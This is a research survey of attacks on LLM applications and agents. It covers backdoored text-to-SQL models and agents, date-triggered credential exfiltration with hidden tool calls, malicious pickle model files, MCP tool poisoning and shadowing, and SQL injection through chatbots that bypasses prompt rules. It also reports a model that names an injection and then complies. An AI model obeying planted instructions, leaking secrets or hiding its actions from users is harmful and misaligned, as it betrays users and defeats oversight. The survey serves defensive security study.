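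The researchers started from Spider, a public collection with 7,000 training questions and their SQL queries. In the poisoned pairs, the question contained a trigger (a command word or unusual punctuation) and the query did one of four things: it cancelled its own condition, made the condition true for every row, forced a delay, or deleted a table. An attack counted as successful if the model's query contained the planted change and also ran on the database. For the cancelled condition, a model with 220 million parameters gave these results:

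| Poisoned share | Approximate number of poisoned pairs | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 61.51% |
| 0.44% | 31 | 79.41% | 56.29% |
| 2.20% | 154 | 80.55% | 57.64% |
| 4.47% | 313 | 85.81% | 60.93% |
| 6.66% | 466 | 76.43% | 60.93% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 79.41% success rate but not the five-point loss in accuracy that came with it, which a developer comparing models might notice. The poison may not have caused that loss, since accuracy was almost back to normal with ten times as much poison, and differences between training runs could explain a gap of this size. Poisoning 0.24% of the pairs (about 17) still gave a success rate of 61.33%, while poisoning 0.11% (about eight) gave zero.

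Success varied with the planted change and the model. The lowest rate in the main experiments was 39.06%, for a 60-million-parameter model and a change that made a query's condition true for every row. The models in these experiments are small, and the clean version of the one in the table answers almost four in ten questions incorrectly. But the attack also worked on more recent models. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model for recognising unsafe content, wrote table-deleting queries in 80.46% of triggered cases after the researchers tuned it on poisoned data.

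Lin and colleagues then ran the malicious queries through two SQL checkers, SQLFluff and SQLLint, and neither caught any of them. This is a weak test because both programs mainly check style and syntax. The only problem SQLFluff reported in a query that would stall the database was that a keyword should start on a new line. The researchers recommend a filter that flags queries containing deletions, forced delays, comment marks or always-true conditions and sends them for review. Such a filter would stop the simplest versions of the attack. But they also trained models to write the always-true condition differently for each table, and a filter that looks for one fixed form would miss those attacks, which succeeded in 52% to 59% of cases on familiar databases.

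ONION, a tool that looks for words that don't fit their sentence, was used to check the questions instead of the queries. It flagged 46% of questions with one command word but none of those with one of the punctuation triggers, and it also flagged 8% of ordinary questions. Tuning the poisoned model again on clean pairs made little difference. One attack's success rate rose from 75.06% to 77.12%, and another's fell from 80.32% to 77.57%.

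An earlier study, *TrojanSQL* (2023), reported success rates of up to 99% for tuned models and 89% for models that were only prompted. Lin and colleagues criticise it for typically poisoning half the data and for not checking whether the malicious queries would run on a real database. Their own experiments did not vary the database account's permissions, so they measure how often a tampered model writes a harmful query that runs, but not how much damage a well-configured account would prevent.

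### Backdoored agents

An agent can do more than query a database, and a trigger can reach it in more ways. The model reads the result of every tool call, so the trigger can be in the user's request or in any later result, such as a web page or a database row.

An attacker usually plants the backdoor by poisoning traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work that developers use to tune new agents. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *BadAgent* with three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, an agent on a Linux machine downloaded and ran the attacker's program, a browsing agent clicked a hidden button, and a shopping agent bought a product the attacker had chosen. These attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, and the agents never took the harmful actions without the trigger.

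*BadAgent* needed at most 500 poisoned traces, but they made up half of the tuning data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the number of examples is low but the contamination is not small. When Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 20%, the attack's success rate on the Linux task fell to 35% with one of their two tuning methods.

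In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) used much less poisoned data. They added 50 poisoned traces, about 2.6% of the total, to the tuning data of a shopping agent based on Llama 2. When the user asked for a certain kind of shoe, the agent searched only for one brand in every test. When the trigger was instead the brand's appearance in the search results, the agent chose that brand in 78% of tests, while clean agents chose it in 7% to 9%.

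In a third attack, the agent used one particular translation tool for every translation. The translation was correct, so the user had no reason to complain, but the tool's operator would have received the user's text. Checking the final answer cannot detect this attack. Even for the two shopping attacks, a detection method the researchers adapted from text classification missed at least 82% of the triggered cases.

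#### Poison in the traces, the base model or the environment

These older models were much less capable than the ones companies use now. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on newer open models and compared three places where the poison could enter. Their first benchmark, τ-Bench, simulates customer service and includes a retailer much like the shop. The second, WebArena, has agents complete tasks on websites. In nearly all their tests, the planted action was a tool call that sent the user's goal or personal data to the attacker's server.

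| Where the poison sat | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning traces | 97.1% success with 100 poisoned samples | 99.1% with 454 |
| Base model, tuned again on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment used to collect the traces | 100% with 200 | 91.7% with 1,242 |

In the first case, a supplier sells or gives the developer traces that include some poisoned ones. On τ-Bench, the researchers added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean samples. Forty poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, leaked data in only 47% of tests even with 200 poisoned samples, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exceeded 99%.

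In the second case, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and tunes it on clean data. The backdoors persisted, but malicious samples had made up half of the base models' tuning data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena, so this is little evidence of whether a backdoor from 100 samples would persist. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a model whose tuning data was only 5% poisoned, rewarding the agent for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate stayed at about 99.6%. An agent can finish the task and still leak the data, so rewarding it for finishing doesn't discourage leaking.

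In the third case, the attacker needs no access to the tuning data or the model. Developers often let a strong model work through tasks and then tune a smaller one on its traces. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool result that the strong model will read. If the strong model obeys them, the smaller model learns from its trace to do the same.

The trigger here is the hidden instruction itself, so the attack is partly an ordinary indirect prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues found that the smaller model already followed the instruction in 17% of τ-Bench tests and 41% of WebArena tests before it was tuned on the poisoned traces. After tuning, those rates rose to 100% and 91.7%.

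The defences performed poorly. Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, flagged between 0% and 7.8% of the directly poisoned samples. The model that flagged the most of these samples on τ-Bench also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. A method that looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity detected every triggered task but raised false alarms on at least 97% of normal ones.

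The best result came from AprielGuard, one of the four guardrail models, which found 69.3% of the WebArena samples from a poisoned environment, with no false alarms. The researchers argue that the 372 samples it missed would still be enough for the attack to work. That is probably too confident. In their own tests, the attack rarely succeeded with 225 samples and almost always succeeded with 454, and they report no test of a model tuned on the filtered data.

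#### Work from 2026

More recent attacks hide the tool call better. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the poisoned traces train an agent to read the user's saved context with one tool and send it out with another, in a request that looks like a web search. If an application allows several calls at once, the agent can send the malicious request alongside a genuine search.

*SilentCall* (2026) uses the date as its trigger. The application includes the date in the system prompt, so no attacker has to plant anything later, and the agent would behave normally in tests run before the chosen year. From then on, whenever the agent makes a legitimate tool call, it adds a second one that sends out credentials. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and the agent's visible answers never mentioned it. The attack was detectable by monitoring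 tool calls as they ran, by sampling more varied outputs from the model, and by examining its weights. Monitoring has an advantage because the second call has to pass through the application even when the agent hides it from the user.

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would last through a developer's later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies this case, in which an attacker poisons only the pretraining data and a developer then trains the agent on clean data. The poisoned documents state in plain prose that a certain trigger calls for a certain action, such as a terminal command or a tool call. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker must also plant it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The paper reports that ordinary-looking file paths can also set off the malicious behaviour, and a user could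 mention one without any help from the attacker.

These text-to-SQL and agent results all come from laboratory demonstrations. The researchers poisoned the models themselves and mostly tested them on benchmarks with tools that allowed the harmful action. The results are strong evidence that a poisoned model can take such actions reliably, but they don't show whether anyone has used a backdoor added through tuning against a real company, or how often a developer's checks would have stopped it. A victim might struggle to recognise such an attack afterwards, because the logs would show the application's own account making a valid call.

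### Model files that run code

Many model publishers supply a chat template with the weights. This small program arranges the system prompt and messages into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a test on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which the template looked for a phrase that a developer might naturally use. When the phrase appeared, the template added a hidden instruction, and the agent put a link to an attacker's script into the web page it was building without telling the developer. In five trials without the phrase, the finished applications contained nothing suspicious. This too is a laboratory demonstration. Auditing the model's weights would not reveal the attack, because the malicious code is in the template.

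A model file can also compromise the host machine before the model runs, so the attacker doesn't need a trigger, a poisoned trace or a tool call. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored object, and these can include calls to functions that run system commands. When a program loads the file, these calls run with that program's permissions. On the shop's server, such code could read the database password from the application's settings and connect to the database.

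People have uploaded files like this to public hubs. The scanning system in *Models Are Codes* (2024) ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face maintained by the Chinese company Ant Group and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. Seventy-six of the models used pickle or a variant, and the other 15 used a feature of Keras, a machine-learning library, that stores custom code inside the model. More than half of all models on the copy relied on pickle-based formats, so a company could not treat every such file as an attack.

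*ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of other malicious models found on Hugging Face, including more than 100 in early 2024 and some in February 2025 that evaded detection by using a damaged pickle file. The loader follows the file's instructions in order, so malicious code near the beginning can run before the loader reaches the damaged part and stops.

These finds are much closer to real-world attacks than anything published on backdoors added through tuning, because the files were on public sites where any developer could download them. But a count of malicious files doesn't show who uploaded them or whether a company loaded one. Security researchers sometimes upload harmful-looking files to test a hub's defences, and the count can include these.

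#### Scanners and safer formats

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for references to functions that can run code, and marks the riskiest in red. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that the scanner flagged 5,137 (38%) of 13,466 files in formats that can run code. That figure mainly reflects the scanner's coverage, which included pickle and formats based on it but missed most others. It is not a malware detection rate, since the files were not known to be malicious. Even for pickle, the scanner depends on lists of permitted and forbidden functions, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that such lists are never complete.

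Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file has no instructions for a loader to run. The step that produces the file still needs protection. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load pickle files, cites research on hijacking the service that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors. The developer also needs to avoid running other code that comes with the model.

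Signatures and hashes can confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that they don't establish that the model behaves safely. The safetensors format doesn't establish this either. If Lin and colleagues saved one of their poisoned models in that format, it would load without running hidden code but would still write the same malicious queries.

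## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions and tool results

An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description or results, without changing the model. The shop's assistant reads this text for all its tools, including those that other companies wrote, and may follow the instructions.

### What ChatGPT plugins could do in 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to other companies' services through plugins. Each plugin ran on its developer's server and had two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model. Once a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT loaded the description written for the model into the conversation.

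In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) drew up a taxonomy of the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another. They checked it against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store by reading the plugins' files and trying the suspicious plugins in ChatGPT.

| Between | Possible attacks | Example from a real plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Taking over a user's machine or accounts, collecting data, misleading the user, overloading a plugin with requests | A plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys |
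| Plugins and the platform | A plugin takes over the conversation, or the platform diverts requests and copies a plugin's data | A plugin for writing Amazon listings made ChatGPT answer only in English |
| Plugins and other plugins | A plugin captures requests meant for a rival, or all requests on a topic | Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question |

They counted 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and 14 that could capture requests on a whole topic.

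The Amazon plugin, AMZPRO, affected conversations even when nobody used it. ChatGPT normally replies in the user's language, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO and asked a question in Urdu, it answered in English. Because of Expedia's wording, ChatGPT sent travel questions to Expedia when two rival travel plugins were enabled, without asking which one the user preferred.

Iqbal and colleagues did not carry out any attacks, and they note that the risky behaviour may have come from bugs or careless design. Their examples show that a tool description could steer a real product, but not that anyone had used one to do harm.

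### How text from an MCP server reaches the model

OpenAI later replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions, and in late 2024 Anthropic introduced MCP. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the courier's MCP server. The shop's application, acting as the client, first requests a list of tools from the server. It adds the t descriptions, including one for each parameter, to the model's context (the text the model reads). The courier's tools then work like the shop's own, except that they run on the courier's server. When a customer asks where her lamp is, the model calls the tracking tool with the parcel number as its argument, and the application adds the server's result to the context too.

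*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes three places where an attacker's text can enter. The tool description influences the model while it plans, the parameter descriptions influence it while it fills in arguments, and the result influences it while it decides what to do next. Whoever runs the server controls all three. A result can also contain text from a third party, such as a delivery note returned by a courier's legitimate tracking tool.

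A tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Suppose the courier's server also offers a currency converter, and its description includes an instruction to send all emails about refunds to the attacker's address. Even if no customer ever asks for a conversion, the description is in the model's context whenever it writes an email, so the model may call the shop's own email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The log then contains only a call to a trusted tool, and the attacker needs no permission to send email.

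### Poisoned descriptions

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments on Cursor, a widely used coding agent. Both are product demonstrations with no reported success rate.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and gave it an extra text parameter. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read a private login key and the user's MCP settings, which often contain credentials for other services, and to put both in the extra parameter. They also instructed it to distract the user with an explanation of addition. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full parameter, so the user could not see the key.

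In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description included the claim that all email had to go to the attacker's address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, because a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool.

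The company also warned that a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them, which it calls a rug pull. The courier's converter could have a harmless description when the shop's developers review it and a malicious one a month later.

### Poisoned results

Malicious instructions that work in a tool's results are much less effective when moved to a tool's description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark for poisoned results, and put them in descriptions. On the open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks the researchers wrote as descriptions. *MCP-ITP* (2026) also notes a steep drop in success when instructions written for results appear in descriptions.

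An instruction in a tool result stands out because the result is usually the most recent text in the model's context. An instruction in a tool description is less noticeable, since the description is one of many and has been there since the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a malicious description therefore needs to include a condition for acting and a plausible reason to act, as well as the action itself, if it is to succeed.

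Attackers can poison tool results without running a server. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, an article about a report by the security company Noma, describes two cases. In ContextCrush, a developer asks Cursor for coding help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contains hidden instructions to copy local files to an attacker's GitHub page. In DockerDash, instructions hidden in the metadata of a Docker image (a packaged program) led Docker's assistant to run an attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Noma's researchers discovered both weaknesses, so the cases are better classed as product demonstrations, although the article presents them as incidents in the wild.

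### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

MCPTox was the first large test of how often tool poisoning works. Wang and colleagues collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and used language models to write 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. Each case combined a harmless request with a poisoned tool description. The harmful action always required one of the server's legitimate tools, and the poisoned tool never ran.

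The tests covered 20 agent settings, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% and reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that only changed an argument of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that used a general rule to make the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 26.7% of the time. Adding emphatic phrases to the tool description raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points.

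The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction.

Better-written attacks can probably succeed more often than this. *MCP-ITP* automatically writes descriptions for tools that never run, and Shaikh and Montaruli report that it reached an 84.2% success rate while evading detection.

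### A test of seven clients

MCPTox tested models, but people use them through clients such as Cursor, which can add warnings or ask for approval. Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four poisoned tools on seven clients in November 2025 (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, March 2026). They rated each outcome safe, partial (the attack ran, but with warnings or limits) or unsafe.

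| Client | Read secret files | Log the user's tool use | Show a phishing link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
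| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

These are product demonstrations on the researchers' own machines. Cursor clearly did worst. The paper's text describes Claude Desktop as having no successful attacks and Cline as consistently secure, but its table shows one partial result for Claude Desktop and shows that Cline ran the remote script. Cursor and Cline ran the scripts when the user explicitly told the agent to run them, so the remote-script test is weaker evidence about poisoned descriptions than the other three tests.

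Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is weak because the clients did not all use the same model. Cursor used its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Several of the safe results also came from the model refusing, so they can't be attributed to the client. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly.

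### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, separated the two influences in a much larger laboratory demonstration, which they ran in July 2026 for a workshop in November. They combined 18 models with 12 ways of connecting a model to tools. Eleven were frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. The twelfth, a baseline, used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

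Each agent could use two MCP servers. An honest server offered tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a malicious one offered the poisoned tools. The researchers put a fake secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything the agent sent to the attacker's address. They then gave the agent an ordinary task. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, of which 2,113 ended in a successful attack and 7,102 in a failed one. The rest produced errors or could not run. The overall attack success rate was therefore

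$$\frac{2{,}113}{2{,}113+7{,}102}\approx 22.9\%$$

A second complete run gave almost the same rate, and 93.5% of the individual combinations had the same outcome.

#### What the frameworks contributed

None of the frameworks was designed to stop tool poisoning. The researchers read the code and found that every framework passes tool descriptions to the model unchecked. Attacks succeeded 23.4% to 26.1% of the time with eight frameworks and 25.3% of the time with the no-framework baseline, so these eight offered essentially no protection.

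Three frameworks stood out for reasons unrelated to any defence:

- AG2 had a success rate of only 4.6%, because it rarely completed the calls that the model wrote.
- Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%. It rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw anything. Without those 250 trials, its rate would be 25%.
- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers suspect that this sidesteps safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

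Although the averages are similar, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 points across the nine similar set-ups, so a developer who has already chosen a model could still benefit from testing it in more than one framework.

#### Which attacks worked

Success depended heavily on how the malicious instruction was written. Descriptions that presented the instruction as a compliance requirement in Chinese or German succeeded 66.0% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never succeeded in 209 trials. The broad class of attack with the highest success rate, 51.9%, targeted how the model fills in a tool's parameters, but it had only 208 trials, about as many as a single scenario would produce.

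The study provides much more evidence about attacks in tool descriptions than in tool results, since 26 of the 45 scenarios put the attack in the description. Every test was also a single exchange, and an attacker who can spread instructions over a long conversation might do better or worse.

### Why written calls and executed calls give different rates

MCPTox counts an attack as successful as soon as the model writes a harmful call to a legitimate tool. That call may still do no damage, because the application may reject it, the user may refuse to approve it, or the tool may lack the necessary permission. The call may also go through without the data the attacker wanted. A count of written calls will therefore be higher than a count of completed thefts from the same trials.

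Shaikh and Montaruli required more than a written call. The framework had to send the call to a tool, or the recording server had to receive a request. They then sorted the 2,113 successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Strongest evidence | Trials | Share of successes | Share of all completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the recording server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached it, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
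| The framework sent the harmful call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The often-quoted 12.1% is a share of the successful attacks. Among all completed trials, the agent verifiably leaked the secret in 2.8%.

That figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the trials in the last row, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the web. A real attacker would run that server and could read whatever the agent put in the call. Another 290 trials involved reading a forbidden file, which requires no network access. The true rate of harm is between 2.8% and 22.9%, depending on what the attacker wants.

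The difference between the two studies' highest rates, 72.8% and 49.7%, doesn't measure how many written calls fail to run, because the studies used different models and attacks and scored one outcome differently. MCPTox counts a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack, on the grounds that it isn't stealthy. Shaikh and Montaruli count such a call as a success if it carries the attacker's address or the secret.

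### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open models that can work with or without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Turning reasoning on made every size of Qwen3 more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 points.

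The evidence on model size is much less consistent. With reasoning enabled, the attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% on the 14-billion, 58.5% on the 32-billion and 50.6% on the 235-billion.

The 2026 results contradict the claim as a general rule:

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Fable 5: 0.4% |
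| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 44.0%; R1: 3.6% |
| Mistral | Large 3: 43.7%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 2: 21.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1%; Llama 4 Scout: 28.1% |
| Others | Amazon Nova Pro: 49.7%; Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8%; GLM-5: 24.3%; Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but Mistral's newest large model was twice as vulnerable as the previous one. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in safety training. Their data fit this, but they had no measure of that investment. The attacks came from published work, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. If so, a low attack success rate shows resistance to known attacks, and new ones might succeed more often.

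Newer models also refuse openly, which hardly ever happened in MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

Some models may have low attack success rates because they use tools poorly. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, at 70.9%, but among the most resistant in Shaikh and Montaruli's 2026 tests, at 3.6%, possibly because it struggled to use tools in the later set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test how often each model completes its task without an attack, so their data can't confirm or rule out this explanation. A model that can't use tools well is hard to exploit through them, so becoming more capable could make it more vulnerable until it also learns to recognise attacks.

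### Scanning and pinning descriptions

A client can look for suspicious text when it first receives a description. Invariant Labs released a program for this, MCP-Scan, ten days after its warning. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program looks for poisoned descriptions and descriptions that have changed.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that flags tool descriptions containing typical instruction patterns, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public servers. The instruction patterns accounted for all 20 rejections.

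The attacks the scanner missed either used another channel, such as the tool's result, or used wording that its patterns didn't cover, such as a policy statement or another language. Six of the nine false alarms came from helpful descriptions that recommended a different tool for some tasks. These resemble shadowing, which also involves instructions about when to use another tool. A stricter scanner would probably catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

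Pinning guards against changes to a tool's description after approval. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each description and compares it with a new hash each time the server lists its tools. Any edit changes the hash, and the client can then block the tool until someone reviews it. This takes little effort and stops rug pulls in the description, but not a tool that was malicious when the shop approved it. It also doesn't cover tool results, which are supposed to change. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the server's version as well and setting stricter boundaries on the data that passes between servers.

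### Who should check the text

The frameworks' developers do not think the job is theirs. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit | Descriptions that change after approval | The host application should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Unverified data from servers | The library should pass information on exactly as the server supplies it |
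| LangChain | Skipped checks on tool inputs | The library works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control the server, which the documentation calls trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

deepset did agree to make the risk clearer in its documentation. Microsoft's answer concerns AutoGen and not AG2, a separate project with the same origins, which is the one that the researchers tested.

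The vendors have a reasonable case. Someone who installs a malicious server on their own machine has already let an attacker run code there, and no filter on descriptions will help with that. A library that silently removed text could also break legitimate tools and, judging by the scanner's results, would probably miss most of the attacks.

Their position is weaker for shadowing. The shop may trust the courier to report where a parcel is without trusting it to decide where refund emails go. Once both sets of descriptions are in the same context, the frameworks give the shop no way to express that difference. Leaving the review to the host application also assumes that users can see what they approve. Cursor's window hid the stolen key, and Huang and colleagues found that even Claude Desktop and Cline made users scroll sideways to read long values.

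OpenAI took a similar view of plugins in 2023, telling Iqbal and colleagues that the issues they reported posed no security risk to the platform. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI did not fix it.

### Malicious packages and skills in the wild

The best-known real-world attack through an MCP server used malicious code in the server and didn't need to deceive a model. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Someone unconnected with Postmark had published it, and early versions worked as advertised. A later version added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. The model called the right tool with the right arguments, so neither scanning the tool's description nor using a model more resistant to malicious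 instructions would have prevented the theft.

Pinning the version would have protected users who installed the package before the change, unless they later chose to update. Many users don't pin versions, and Help Net Security notes that servers set to use the latest version fetch new code each time the agent loads them.

Attackers also distribute skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads into its context for a particular kind of task. In February 2026 Koi reported more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the OpenClaw agent. Most told users to first install another program, which was malware that steals passwords. These attacks mainly deceived people, but an agent with permission to install software could follow the same instructions. The number of uploads doesn't show how many people were affected.

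Skills are usually static files that users update by hand, so an attacker has less opportunity to change one after approval. But they are harder to monitor than tools. A company can log each call to an MCP server. With a skill, according to Help Net Security, it can see that the skill has loaded but can only guess which later actions the skill caused.

According to Help Net Security, someone carried out a real attack by using a proposed code change on GitHub to hijack Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. The change added instructions for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

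Poisoned descriptions are harder to count. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged a similar share of harmless descriptions. Many of the servers in the 2025 study may therefore contain only forceful but harmless documentation, like Expedia's.

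## Software flaws behind the tool interface

A well-meaning developer can also write a dangerous tool. If the tool passes the model's text to a database, a shell or a code interpreter without checking it, an attacker can use methods much older than language models. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) traces these attacks to applications that trust the model's output. The developer assumes that a query is safe because the application's own model wrote it, even though it was written in response to an outsider's request.

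### How the model's output becomes a command

The possible harm and the remedy depend on which component receives the text:

| Component | What the model supplies | What can go wrong | Ordinary fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | An SQL query | The query reads or deletes other people's records | Parameterised queries and an account with few permissions |
| Code interpreter | A short program, such as a calculation | The program reads passwords and files on the server | A sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the machine |
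| System shell | A file name or address that becomes part of a command | Extra characters add a second command | Starting the program without a shell, after validating the input |
| Web client | The address of a page to fetch | The server fetches a page from the company's internal network | A list of permitted addresses |

Parameterised queries help only if the model fills in a value, such as an order number, in a query that the developer wrote.

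Attackers can exploit some flaws only by getting the model to write a harmful query or program. They can exploit others without going through the model, for example by sending a request directly to the tool's server, so a more resistant model doesn't help against those. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities, also uses two classes, "LLM-in-the-loop" and "LLM-ecosystem".

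### From a chat message to a database command

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, studied chatbots that write their own SQL. They built a job website with a chatbot based on LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications. LangChain gives the model the user's question and a description of the database, runs the query the model writes, and returns the results to the model so it can answer. The chatbot's database account had every permission, so the model was the only safeguard.

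The researchers ran each attack 30 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With LangChain's standard prompt, the model did whatever the user asked. Requests to delete a table, change another person's phone number and list the contents of the user table worked every time.

They then added rules to the prompt. One forbade queries that change data. The model followed this rule when the attacker only asked it to ignore its instructions, but broke the rule every time the message also contained a made-up record of the forbidden command running successfully. Another forbade showing users anyone else's records. The attacker could get around it just by claiming to be the other user.

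#### When stored text steers the model

The researchers also tested indirect prompt injection through the database. Users can post jobs on the site, which stores each description in its database. In one test, a description contained an instruction to answer that there were no jobs. When another user asked about the available jobs, the query returned this description along with the genuine ones, and the model followed the instruction. The attack worked every time on a simple chatbot that runs one query per question, and 60% of the time on an agent that can run several.

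The agent also allowed a more serious attack, in which a malicious job description led it to change another user's email address to the attacker's. This would let the attacker take over that account. The person who triggered the attack had asked an innocent question, and the agent answered it without mentioning the malicious job description. The attack worked in all 30 runs.

The researchers tried to repeat these attacks on six other models, although two were too unreliable to run as agents. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack, and the email attack did not work on it. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the query. All seven models are now old, and Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest that some current models follow far fewer planted instructions. The high success rates are therefore out of date, but a chatbot whose account can change any record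 is still badly configured, whichever model it uses.

#### Four defences

Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing open-source bookshop application and tested four defences on it. They planted the indirect attacks in product reviews. Without defences, every attack worked. Both the job website and the bookshop were laboratory demonstrations.

| Defence | What it blocked | Added time |
|---|---|---|
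| Read-only database account | All changes to data, including the email attack | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query | Reading other users' records | 1.87 ms |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' records | 0.7 ms |
| A second model that checks query results | Both attacks through stored text | 0.35 to 0.51 s |

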